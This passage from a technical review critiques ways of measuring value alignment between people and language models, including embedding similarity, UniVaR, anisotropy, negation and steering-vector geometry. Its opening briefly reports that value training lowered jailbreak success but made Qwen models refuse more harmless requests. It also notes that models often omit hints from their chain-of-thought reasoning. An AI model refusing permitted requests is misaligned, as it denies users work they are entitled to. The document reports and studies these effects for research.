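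The second method also made the models harder to jailbreak. On one test, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 14.7% of the time, down from 26.2% before training, whereas preference training raised the rate by 11.4 percentage points. Training on shuffled judgements produced about a fifth of the improvement, so part of it had other causes. The three Qwen models also refused more harmless requests. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation between existing models, because the researchers changed the relations between values.

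Relations between values can also help predict the side effects of training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models towards one value at a time and measured how their support for other values changed. Similarity between the values' internal representations predicted these changes with a rank correlation of up to 0.45, compared with 0.05 for similarity between written descriptions of the values. The tables of internal similarities also agreed across models, at 0.84 on average. This shows that these models have a common structure, which people may or may not share.

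### The same structure with opposite priorities

In the earlier example, a person rated benevolence, security, self-direction and power 6, 5, 3 and 2, and the reversed profile was 2, 3, 5 and 6. In both profiles, benevolence is one point from security and four points from power, and the other gaps match too. The correlation between the profiles is −1, but representational similarity analysis on these gaps therefore gives a perfect score of 1, as does Procrustes alignment.

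The same thing can happen with whole populations. Suppose every simulated respondent rated power two points higher and benevolence two points lower, on a scale with enough room for the change. The average priorities could reverse, but every correlation between values would stay the same, as would any map drawn from them, so the method used in *Teaching Values to Machines* couldn't detect the change.

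Forbidding reflections wouldn't solve this. Multidimensional scaling can draw the same distances as either of two mirror images, so without reflections the score would depend on which image the software produced. On a two-dimensional map, reversing both axes is also the same as rotating the map by half a turn, so it would still be allowed. Zheng and colleagues use three dimensions and allow any rotation or reflection, so reversing all three axes doesn't change their score either.

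*Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023) separates two ways in which people can differ. They can reach different judgements, as when one person believes that vaccines are safe and another doesn't, or they can represent the subject differently. Relational comparison addresses only the second kind of difference. It would miss the difference between a politician who puts power first and a nurse who puts benevolence first if they agree completely about how the two values conflict.

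A technique called unfolding can bring priorities back by putting respondents and values on the same map, with each respondent closest to the values they rate highest. Turning or flipping the map moves the respondents along with the values, so the politician stays near power and the nurse near benevolence. A researcher could add a model to the map as another respondent, but comparing its position with a person's would again require their ratings to mean the same thing.

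## What does similarity between text embeddings say about values?

Free text has no rating scale for people and models to use differently, and an embedding model can turn any piece of it into a vector. A researcher can therefore skip the questionnaire and compare what people and models write:

1. Collect answers to the same moral questions from a person and a model.
2. Run each answer through an embedding model.
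3. Average each respondent's vectors.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages and report it as an alignment score.

Averaging alone can push this score close to 1. Suppose each answer's embedding has a part that all the answers share, for example because they are on the same topic, and an individual part of the same length, at right angles to the shared part and to every other answer's individual part. Two single answers then have a cosine of 0.5. Averaging 100 answers per respondent mostly cancels the individual parts but keeps the shared part, so the cosine between two respondents' averages rises to 0.99 without any change in their values.

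### UniVaR

In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that questionnaires with 10 or 19 dimensions miss much of what models value, and that ordinary embeddings mix values with wording. They trained an embedding called UniVaR (Universal Value Representation) to keep the value content of a model's answers and drop the rest.

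The researchers started from 87 values in established research, including Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey. Language models wrote questions about each value, such as whether to put one's own needs or the community's first. After filtering and paraphrasing, the researchers had 21,480 questions, which they translated into 25 languages and put to language models. They then translated all the answers back into English so that the language wouldn't identify the source. This produced about a million question-answer pairs. They used eight models for training data and kept another seven for testing.

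No human judgement about values enters the training. Cahyawijaya and colleagues assume that each model has its own set of values in each language, so GPT-4 in English and GPT-4 in Chinese count as two sources. There are 127 sources in total. At each training step, the encoder (the network that produces the vectors) receives two samples of question-answer pairs from each of $B$ sources. Training minimises the InfoNCE loss:

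$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_i')/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(\text{sim}(z_i,z_j')/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the vectors for the two samples from source $i$, sim is a similarity function, and the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near samples from far ones. The loss falls when two samples from the same source are closer to each other than to samples from other sources.

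The encoder therefore learns whatever stays constant across a source's answers, which could be the source's values or a habit of listing pros and cons. The loss also pushes two sources' embeddings apart even if their values are identical, so distance in UniVaR doesn't directly measure how much their values differ.

The researchers tested how often UniVaR could identify the source of an answer to a new question from the answer's nearest neighbours. It was right 20.37% of the time, compared with 0.78% for guessing and at most 4.03% for seven ordinary embeddings. When they instead trained a linear classifier on each embedding, the gap was much smaller, with 18.67% for UniVaR and 11.76% for the best alternative. Ordinary embeddings apparently contain much of the same information, but the distances between their vectors don't reflect it well.

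A control test used questions that don't involve values, such as how to implement an algorithm in Python. UniVaR's accuracy fell to 2.55%, slightly below that of every ordinary embedding. This is good evidence that UniVaR doesn't rely on features common to all of a model's writing, but weaker evidence that it relies on values instead. UniVaR was trained only on questions about values, so it might not detect a model's style in an answer about code. It might also be detecting refusals and careful hedging, which are much more common in answers to moral questions.

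Cahyawijaya and colleagues also mapped the answers with UMAP, a technique that reduces vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Answers in the same language clustered, largely regardless of the model. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were near one another, as were Indonesian, Malaysian and Arabic. English was some distance from French and German, much as English-speaking countries form their own group on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map.

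The resemblance between the two maps is suggestive, but it was judged by eye, and the UniVaR map includes no data from people. Machine translation could explain part of the clustering, because texts translated from the same language may share traces of the translation. UniVaR picked up fewer of these traces than the other embeddings did, and such traces don't easily explain why Arabic is near Indonesian, an unrelated language.

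The map also doesn't show which values separate two clusters. To identify those values, the researchers read examples. In one, ChatGPT stressed free choice about vaccination in English and social responsibility in Chinese. The researchers describe UniVaR as a tool for inspecting models and "not a benchmark on the adequacy of human value alignment".

### A direction for wellbeing

An embedding can contain information about human judgements even if nobody trained it on values. An early experiment showed this with about 23,000 pairs of short scenarios. People had ranked the two scenarios in each pair by how pleasant they were. In one pair, someone buys a new toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt their gums.

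Researchers put pairs of scenarios into prompts, such as one stating that the first is more pleasant than the second. They embedded each prompt with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and subtracted the embedding of the same prompt with the scenarios swapped. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these differences varied most. Using this direction alone, they identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older language model, reached 74.6% after training on about 14,000 labelled pairs, whereas the new method needed labels only to determine which end of the direction was pleasant. The 73.7% somewhat overstates the new method's accuracy, because it was the best result from many combinations of model and prompt.

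The subtraction removes most of what the two scenarios share, including the toothbrush. An ordinary cosine between two embeddings uses all 1,536 dimensions, so the wellbeing direction may hardly affect it.

### How rescaling changes a cosine

A cosine between learned vectors can also be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proved this for a kind of film recommendation model. The model gives each user and film a vector, and predicts a user's interest in a film from the dot product of their vectors (the sum of the products of corresponding entries).

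Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a user has the vector (2, 1). The predictions are 3 for the first film and 1 for the second. Now multiply the first entry of each film's vector by three and divide the user's first entry by three. The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the films has changed:

| Change to the film vectors | Film vectors | Cosine between films |
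|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 0 |
| First axis stretched threefold | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.8 |
| Second axis stretched threefold | (1, 3) and (1, −3) | −0.8 |

The same predictions are compatible with the films being unrelated, very similar or nearly opposite. In general, if the rows of $P$ are user vectors, the rows of $Q$ are film vectors, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that stretches the axes, then

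$$(PD)(QD^{-1})^{\top}=PDD^{-1}Q^{\top}=PQ^{\top}$$

Whether training leaves this freedom depends on the penalty that it places on large numbers to prevent overfitting. Steck and colleagues write the user vectors as $XA$ and the film vectors as $B$, where $X$ is the data, and compare two objectives:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \lVert X-XAB^{\top}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert^2$$

$$\min_{A,B}\ \lVert X-XAB^{\top}\rVert^2+\lambda\left(\lVert XA\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2\right)$$

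The upper objective depends only on the product $AB^{\top}$, so the axes can be rescaled without changing its value. With as many dimensions as films, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different films exactly zero. The lower objective penalises the user and film vectors separately, which fixes the scale of each axis. The solution is then unique except for rotations, which don't affect cosines. However, a unique cosine isn't necessarily a good measure of similarity, and Steck and colleagues don't settle whether this one is.

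Training a model on cosine similarity also removes the freedom to stretch axes arbitrarily. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) adds that scaling vectors to length one works only during training, because by the end of training the stretching has already changed their directions. UniVaR instead avoids the problem by passing both samples through the same encoder, so stretching an axis stretches both vectors and changes the loss.

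The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar problems, because training may penalise different layers in different ways, but they don't demonstrate it. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) argues more generally that a reversible change of coordinates preserves all the information in a representation but can change its cosines. This is true of any set of vectors, but it is more worrying for the internal activations of a language model trained only to predict text than for an embedding model trained on cosines, because training on cosines gives the embedding model's particular coordinates a meaning.

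### Vectors that point the same way

Cosines can also be high because most of a model's vectors point in roughly the same direction, which researchers call anisotropy. A related problem is a single dimension that varies far more than the rest and so dominates the comparison. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured both in 19 encoders, including these:

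| Encoder | Average cosine between random pairs | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

GPT-2, RoBERTa and Qwen are language models, while the other three were built to produce embeddings. Two random texts have a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with E5-large, so the same score between a model's answer and a person's would be unremarkable there, though unusually high with all-mpnet-base. An embedding-based alignment score therefore can't be interpreted without the average score for unrelated texts.

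The two columns measure different things. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) explains that the average cosine approaches 1 when the mean of the vectors is far from zero, and is zero when the mean is zero, however unevenly the vectors are spread. E5-large has a mean far from zero but no dominant dimension. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) therefore also reports IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance is spread and doesn't change when the mean shifts.

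The simplest correction, mean-centring, subtracts the average of many embeddings from each one. This removes the shared direction but leaves any dominant dimension in place. Another correction removes the directions with the most variance. When Parupudi removed the top ten from the nine encoders with the most dominant dimensions, the average correlation between cosines and the datasets' labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions made little difference. In the other ten encoders, removing the top ten lowered the correlation by 0.014, because those directions contained useful information. A third correction is whitening. Like Mahalanobis distance, it gives every direction the same variance, which can amplify noise.

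None of these corrections separates values from the rest of a text's content. *A Decade of News Forum Interactions* (2025) subtracted the average embedding of 1.2 million reader comments, and comments on the same topic, such as refugees or football, were still more similar than comments on different topics. An even spread also isn't always desirable, since Rudman and Eickhoff found that making representations less evenly spread improved performance on most of the tasks they tried.

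### Same topic, opposite stance

"Obey your parents" and "do not obey your parents" share three of their five words. They also share a topic, so an embedding can place them close together although they express opposite values. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show why by splitting each embedding into a part $c$ for the thing of interest, such as stance, and a part $z$ for everything else:

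$$\cos=\frac{c_1\cdot c_2+z_1\cdot z_2}{\sqrt{\lVert c_1\rVert^2+\lVert z_1\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\lVert c_2\rVert^2+\lVert z_2\rVert^2}}$$

If $z$ is much longer than $c$, the cosine mostly reflects topic and wording. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) from the film example could represent one sentence for obedience and one against it, with the 3 standing for topic and wording and the 1 and −1 for stance. Their cosine is 0.8. The sentence "children should do what their mother and father say" has the same stance as "obey your parents", but if the different wording reduces the cosine between their $z$ parts to 0.6, their overall cosine is 0.64, so the contradiction scores higher than the paraphrase.

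Real embeddings often place a sentence closer to its negation than to a harmless rewording. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that had a harmless change of two words, and 0.98 with a version that had "not" inserted. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most of the embedding models tested placed a headline about polar bears and obesity closer to its negation than to a paraphrase.

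Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested for the problem using people's actual opinions. Their 11 datasets came from online deliberations in which participants wrote their views and then voted on or rated other statements. They checked how often the statement a participant preferred was also closer to the participant's own text. They then had GPT-4o write two versions of 875 participants' texts, one that kept the opinion but changed the words and one that reversed the opinion but kept most of the words. The version with the same opinion was the correct match for the original.

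| Encoder | Real statements | Rewritten statements | Rewritten statements, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

Guessing would score 50%. All-mpnet-base, whose random pairs have an average cosine near zero, had almost the lowest score of any encoder on the rewritten statements, so correcting anisotropy wouldn't have helped much. The researchers designed the rewrites to be misleading, so the low percentages don't measure how often encoders fail on ordinary text. In real discussions, people with the same opinion often use similar words, which makes cosine similarity somewhat useful as a rough guide. But this may not hold between people and a language model, which can argue either side in much the same style.

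The last column shows the effect of training the encoders on similar rewrites of other texts. This training helped much less with real statements, where sentence-T5-XL improved from 65.2% to 68.6%. Blair and colleagues got better results by using participants' votes. For each dataset, they left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and fitted a projection onto the 20 dimensions that best predicted the votes. Distances in this smaller space were right for 77.6% of real statements and 81.1% of rewritten ones. The embedding therefore already contained information about stance, as text-embedding-ada-002 did about wellbeing, but other information outweighed it in the full cosine similarity.

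*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) found that reversing an instruction usually left most of its words intact (an overlap of about 0.72), while restating it faithfully replaced nearly all of them (about 0.06). A test that ignores this difference makes embeddings look worse than they are. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two best encoders gave the paraphrase the higher cosine in about 79% to 90% of comparisons. These figures come from only ten pairs of each kind per task. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in a model trained on images and text, adding "not" shifted the embeddings of different concepts in a similar direction (the shifts had an average cosine of 0.62), but this shared direction had little effect on the model's similarity scores.

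Instructions don't reliably solve the problem. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) asked embedding models to find arguments for or against a claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Training on pairs of opposing arguments reduced this to 2%. On another dataset, however, the same training made the model somewhat less sensitive to topic, and the share of arguments that had the right stance but concerned a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

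A simpler approach is to compare each text with examples from both sides. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) averages the embeddings of human-written texts in favour of a position, does the same for texts against it, and classifies a new text by which average is closer. In the parents example, the averages might be (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their difference is (0, 2), so the topic cancels and only stance affects the classification. However, someone has to label texts for every topic.

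### When cosine similarity is a reasonable measure

Cosine similarity can still be useful despite these problems. On the ten encoders without a strongly dominant dimension, Parupudi found that the best alternative measure improved the correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. Those encoders' cosine similarities had an average correlation of 0.857 with human ratings on a standard test of sentence similarity. But on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words and often differ in meaning, the correlation was only 0.236. A measure that agrees with people on one kind of similarity may therefore not agree with them on another, and a test of sentence meaning can't validate a score for shared values.

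Li and colleagues recommend a set of checks for any social measure based on embeddings. Applied to values, they are:

- **Stability.** The score should change little with a different encoder of the same kind or a small change in how the texts are prepared.
- **Convergence.** It should agree with an independent measure, such as people's ratings of whether two texts express the same values.
- **Discrimination.** Topic, length and style shouldn't account for most of the score. Opposed statements with matched wording are a demanding test.
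- **Added information.** Predictions of people's ratings from topic, length and style should improve when the score is added to them.
- **Known groups.** It should separate texts that experts agree express very different values.
- **Prediction.** It should predict something outside the texts, such as how their writers vote.

Li and colleagues demonstrated some of these checks on a score for gratitude in online comments. Eight versions of the score agreed well, with a reliability of 0.85, but topic alone explained 78% of its variation. The score was still slightly useful. Given a comment that people had labelled as grateful and one they hadn't, topic, length and style ranked the pair correctly 96.6% of the time, and adding the score raised this to 98.3%. Li and colleagues also reviewed 17 influential papers that measure social concepts from text. None fully showed that its measure was distinct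 from things like topic and style, and only one showed that its measure predicted an outside outcome.

UniVaR's Python questions partly check discrimination. To check convergence, researchers could ask people with known value profiles to answer UniVaR's questions, then test whether people with similar profiles get similar vectors.

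## What do the angles between steering vectors show?

A steering vector comes from inside the model that writes the text, and adding it changes what the model writes. It could therefore be more direct evidence of the model's own values than an embedding, which a model computes from text that already exists. The angle between two steering vectors may also be such evidence, depending partly on how researchers obtain them.

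### Two ways to find a direction

The standard method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), uses questions that each have two answers, only one of which expresses the value. For security, the question might be whether a city should install street cameras. One answer is that cameras keep residents safe, and the other is that they cost too much to maintain. The researcher runs the question through the model with each answer in turn, records the activations of one layer, and averages the differences over $N$ questions:

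$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(q_i,y_i^{+})-a(q_i,y_i^{-})\right]$$

Here $a$ is the activation vector, $q_i$ the question, $y_i^{+}$ the answer that expresses the value and $y_i^{-}$ the one that doesn't. The subtraction cancels the topic of cameras, and averaging mostly removes the peculiarities of single questions. The resulting vector $v$ contains whatever consistently distinguishes the two kinds of answer, which should include the value but could also include a difference in style. To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of $v$ to the same layer while the model answers a new question.

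Optimisation methods start from the output instead. A computer adjusts $v$ in small steps until adding it makes the model prefer the desired answers. One version minimises

$$L(v)=-\log P_v(y^{+})-\log\left(1-P_v(y^{-})\right)$$

where $P_v$ is the probability of an answer when $v$ is added. This formula doesn't refer to how the model represents security, so any vector that produces the right answers is a solution.

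### Twenty values and 190 angles

Abootorabi and colleagues tested whether vectors from either kind of method are arranged like the Schwartz circle. They built 26,428 examples, nearly all from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. They turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used its premise as the answer that expresses the value, and had a language model write a value-neutral alternative answer. The examples cover Schwartz's 19 refined values plus "objectivity", the pursuit of truth and rationality. For each value, they used 180 examples to find its direction and 20 to test it.

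Twenty values on a circle are 18 degrees apart if the spacing is equal. For values $b$ and $c$ that are $k$ steps apart by the shorter route, the theoretical similarity is

$$T_{bc}=\cos(18^\circ\times k)$$

The theoretical similarity between two values is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the 20 steering vectors from each one, computed the cosine for all 190 pairs, and correlated the ranks of these cosines with those of the theoretical similarities.

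They compared seven methods. Four of them, CAA, SAS, SphericalSteer and ODESteer, use differences between activations. SAS first rewrites the activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. SphericalSteer rotates an activation towards the direction, and ODESteer moves it along a curved path. The other three methods start from the desired output. OPT minimises the loss above, BiPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and COLD-Steer estimates how one step of training would shift the activations. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the circle and, for the base models, how many percentage points the method added to the model's rate of choosing the answer that expresses the value.

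| Method | Qwen3.5-9B, base | Gain | Qwen3.5-9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1-8B, base | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | 8.9 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 9.6 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
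| No steering (raw activations) | 0.22 | – | 0.13 | 0.24 | – |

On Qwen, OPT steered about as well as SAS, but the angles between its vectors hardly matched the circle. Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that optimisation may find shortcuts that change the answer without using the model's representation of the value. Their claim that the two kinds of method steer comparably doesn't hold on Llama, where three of the four activation-based methods gained about three times as much as the optimisation methods. But weak steering can't fully explain a poor match to the circle, because ODESteer gained only 6.6 points on Llama and still had a correlation of 0.31.

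Larger models followed the circle more closely. With CAA, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model tested to 0.46 in the largest, and from 0.13 to 0.41 across three sizes of Gemma 3. The correlation for the Qwen models' raw activations did not rise steadily with size. Comparisons between families are less certain. The paper reports a correlation for CAA on Llama 3.1-8B of 0.50 in its comparison of methods but 0.37 in its comparison of models, and doesn't explain the difference, so a gap of 0.1 between two families may mean little.

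Instruction tuning lowered the correlation for every method on Qwen. The correlation measures only how the vectors are arranged, so the drop doesn't show that the tuned model has worse values. The tuning may have rearranged the values or added something to the activations that obscures the arrangement.

### How strong is the evidence for a circle?

The p-value for the correlation of 0.51 is below one in ten trillion, but it comes from an ordinary test that treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. The pairs come from only 20 vectors, each in 19 pairs, so one badly estimated vector can distort 19 cosines. A permutation test, which shuffles the value labels, would avoid this problem, but the appendix on metrics describes only the ordinary test. Randomly reordering 20 centred vectors would usually give correlations between about −0.15 and 0.15, so 0.51 would very probably pass a permutation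 test. But the extreme p-value is unreliable, and correlations around 0.2 are much less secure.

The vectors may follow the circle because many arguments appeal to more than one value. A permutation test would not test this explanation. The original collection's 9,324 arguments supplied 25,517 examples, so an argument appears under nearly three values on average. If arguments for benevolence often appeal to universalism too, averaging them will produce similar vectors for both. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with about half of the examples labelled with a single value. On Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA, while the optimisation methods stayed below 0.08. They note that the raw activations' correlation also fell, which suggests that the change of examples was partly responsible. Still, mixed arguments probably account for some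 of the original correlation.

The wording of the answers is a less likely explanation. People wrote most of the answers that express a value, and a language model wrote the neutral ones. But paraphrasing the questions and both answers left CAA's correlation at 0.46. With a new sample of examples, it was 0.44.

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, used two controls that would help here. They trained software to detect Schwartz's values in sentences, and compared Schwartz's circle with a randomly ordered circle and with a table of how often labels occur together. Training the software to respect the circle brought only small gains, which were no larger for Schwartz's order than for a random one. Without the random circle, they might have attributed those gains to Schwartz's theory. The co-occurrence table would be the more useful control for steering vectors. If it predicted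 the cosines as well as the circle does, the vectors might reflect which values people mention together rather than which motives conflict.

The equal spacing is also an assumption. Schwartz's work allows for unequal gaps, and "objectivity" isn't one of his 19 values. Objectivity is ten steps from societal security on the 20-value circle, so the theoretical matrix makes the pursuit of truth and the stability of society exact opposites. On Yeste and Rosso's circle of 19 values, societal security has no exact opposite and is equally far from tolerance and independent thought. Using ranks only partly solves the problem, because moving one value changes the order of many pairs.

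Abootorabi and colleagues also tried moral foundations theory, which divides their six foundations into two that protect individuals and four that bind groups. Vectors from the activation-based methods were more similar within these two sets than between them. But there are only 15 ways to divide six foundations into two and four, so even the best possible separation would arise by chance one time in 15, and this result adds little evidence by itself.

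### Why a negative cosine need not mean conflict

Mean-centring the 20 vectors is a reasonable way to remove what they share, but it forces some of the cosines to be negative. The centred vectors add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths, scaling them to length one gives vectors $u_1,\dots,u_{20}$ that still add up to zero, so

$$0=\Bigl\lVert\sum_{b}u_b\Bigr\rVert^2=20+2\sum_{b<c}\cos(u_b,u_c)$$

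The 190 cosines therefore add up to −10 and average −1/19, or about −0.05. The effect is larger with fewer vectors. If three vectors of equal length all have cosines of 0.9 with one another, centring changes each cosine to −0.5, although the values the vectors represent are no more in conflict than before.

A negative cosine after centring means only that two vectors are less similar than is typical of the set. The average of −0.05 doesn't affect the rank correlation, and the theoretical matrix has the same average. But a reader can't conclude from a cosine of −0.3 between power and universalism that the model represents them as opposed without also looking at the vectors before centring.

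The same caution applies to the transfer tests, in which Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards one value and measured the change in accuracy on each of the others. They subtracted row and column averages because some directions steer strongly and some values are easy to improve. Suppose that steering towards benevolence adds 12 points for universalism and 4 for power, and that the average is 8. The adjusted figures are +4 and −4, so steering seems to have suppressed power, even though the model chose power more often than before.

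With that qualification, the effects of the activation-based methods tended to decline with distance on the circle. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady decline, these methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83 on Qwen, compared with 0.08 to 0.20 for the optimisation methods. Similar vectors should have similar effects, so it isn't surprising that transfer followed the angles, but it does suggest that the angles affect the model's output.

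Across the seven methods and two models, one measure of transfer correlated at 0.84 with fit to the circle and at 0.78 with simple accuracy gain. With only 14 observations, that difference isn't meaningful, although the gap was wider (0.18) on a measure that uses only the order of the effects.

### Different vectors with the same effect

If two vectors steer equally well but point in different directions, steering can't show which of them is "the" security direction. Suppose activations have three entries, and the output depends only on the first. The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, −4, 0) then have exactly the same effect, but the cosine between them is −0.28. An optimisation method could return either, because both give the same loss.

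Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument in general form. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the change in output is approximately $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0=0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv$$

and an unlimited number of vectors have the same effect as $v$. The argument is sound wherever such a $v_0$ exists, but their experiments support it less well than they suggest. On two models and five traits, they added random directions at right angles to a steering vector. Software that scored the outputs for traits such as politeness detected little change. However, when the added direction was as long as the steering vector, it changed the model's raw output scores by between 54% and 105% as much as the steering itself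 had. The outputs clearly differed, even if the trait scores did not.

They also compared CAA vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores were similar. Two nearly opposite vectors would also get similar scores if neither had much effect, and comparing them only with each other can't rule this out.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by comparing each model's behaviour with and without the vector. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and steered the models towards mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Steering worked reliably only on the largest model, Gemma 3 12B. On one set of questions, four ways of building the vector raised its rate of mentioning the hint by 24 to 28 percentage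 points, even though one of the four was optimised towards a sentence that mentions no specific hint. Some vectors with similar effects also had similar directions. Two averaging methods, one using the model's own reasoning and the other using template sentences, produced vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.80. But a vector built from a different set of questions also worked on other sets, although it did not point in the same direction as the vectors built from those sets. It came from an early layer, which makes the angles harder to interpret.

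Even averaging at a single layer doesn't guarantee a unique direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) applied CAA to 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. With 200 to 500 examples, drawing a new sample gave almost the same vector (a cosine above 0.99). But changing the prompt format while keeping the same examples gave vectors whose cosines with each other ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, even though they steered about equally well. A map of the angles between values may therefore depend on the prompt format. Abootorabi and colleagues' paraphrasing test is reassuring about wording, but format should be tested separately.

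Steering also pushed about a third of individual answers the wrong way in Braun and colleagues' study. It worked best when the differences for single examples pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same finding. The size of the differences seems to matter less. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between size and steering quality across 50 behaviours. A simple check on a value vector is therefore to report how closely the differences behind it agree in direction. If they point in very different directions, their average is a poor summary, and its angle with another value's vector means little.

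The cosine between two values also needs to be compared with the cosine between two estimates of the same value. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) made this comparison for emotions in a speech model, using separate groups of speakers. The direction for "angry" had a cosine of 0.65 with the "angry" direction from other speakers and 0.60 with "surprise", so the cosine between the two emotions was nearly as high as the data allowed. The apparent similarity between emotions fell by about a third when the two directions came from different speakers. Arguments shared between values could inflate cosines in the same way.

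### Which inner product?

Even a unique pair of vectors has a definite angle only once someone has chosen an inner product, the rule for multiplying vectors that defines lengths and angles. The ordinary rule is the dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show that training a model to predict text doesn't select this rule. In its last step, the model represents the text so far, $x$, by a vector $\lambda(x)$ and each possible next word, $y$, by a vector $\gamma(y)$. The probability of the word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y))$. For any invertible matrix $A$,

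$$\left(A^{-\top}\lambda(x)\right)^{\top}\left(A\gamma(y)\right)=\lambda(x)^{\top}\gamma(y)$$

so transforming both sets of vectors leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the angles between words. This extends the rescaling problem with film recommendations from stretching the axes to any invertible transformation.

Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by a principle: concepts that can vary independently should be at right angles. For example, a word's language and its gender can vary independently, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. Under some further assumptions, this leads to a family of rules that they call causal inner products. The simplest is

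$$\langle u,w\rangle_C=u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}w$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Like Mahalanobis distance, it gives less weight to directions in which the data vary a lot. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.8, but they are at right angles under this rule if the entries are uncorrelated and the first has nine times the variance of the second. In a test with 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, most pairs came out nearly at right angles, while related concepts, such as pairs of languages, often did not.

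*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions tend to be nearly at right angles anyway, so finding right angles is weak evidence that the rule reflects meaning.

The causal inner product is also awkward for values. A text can endorse both power and universalism, either one, or neither, so the two values arguably count as independent by Park and colleagues' definition. The inner product is designed to put independent concepts at right angles, so the Schwartz circle would disappear. The angles were supposed to show whether two values are independent or in conflict, so a researcher can't assume the answer when choosing how to measure the angles.

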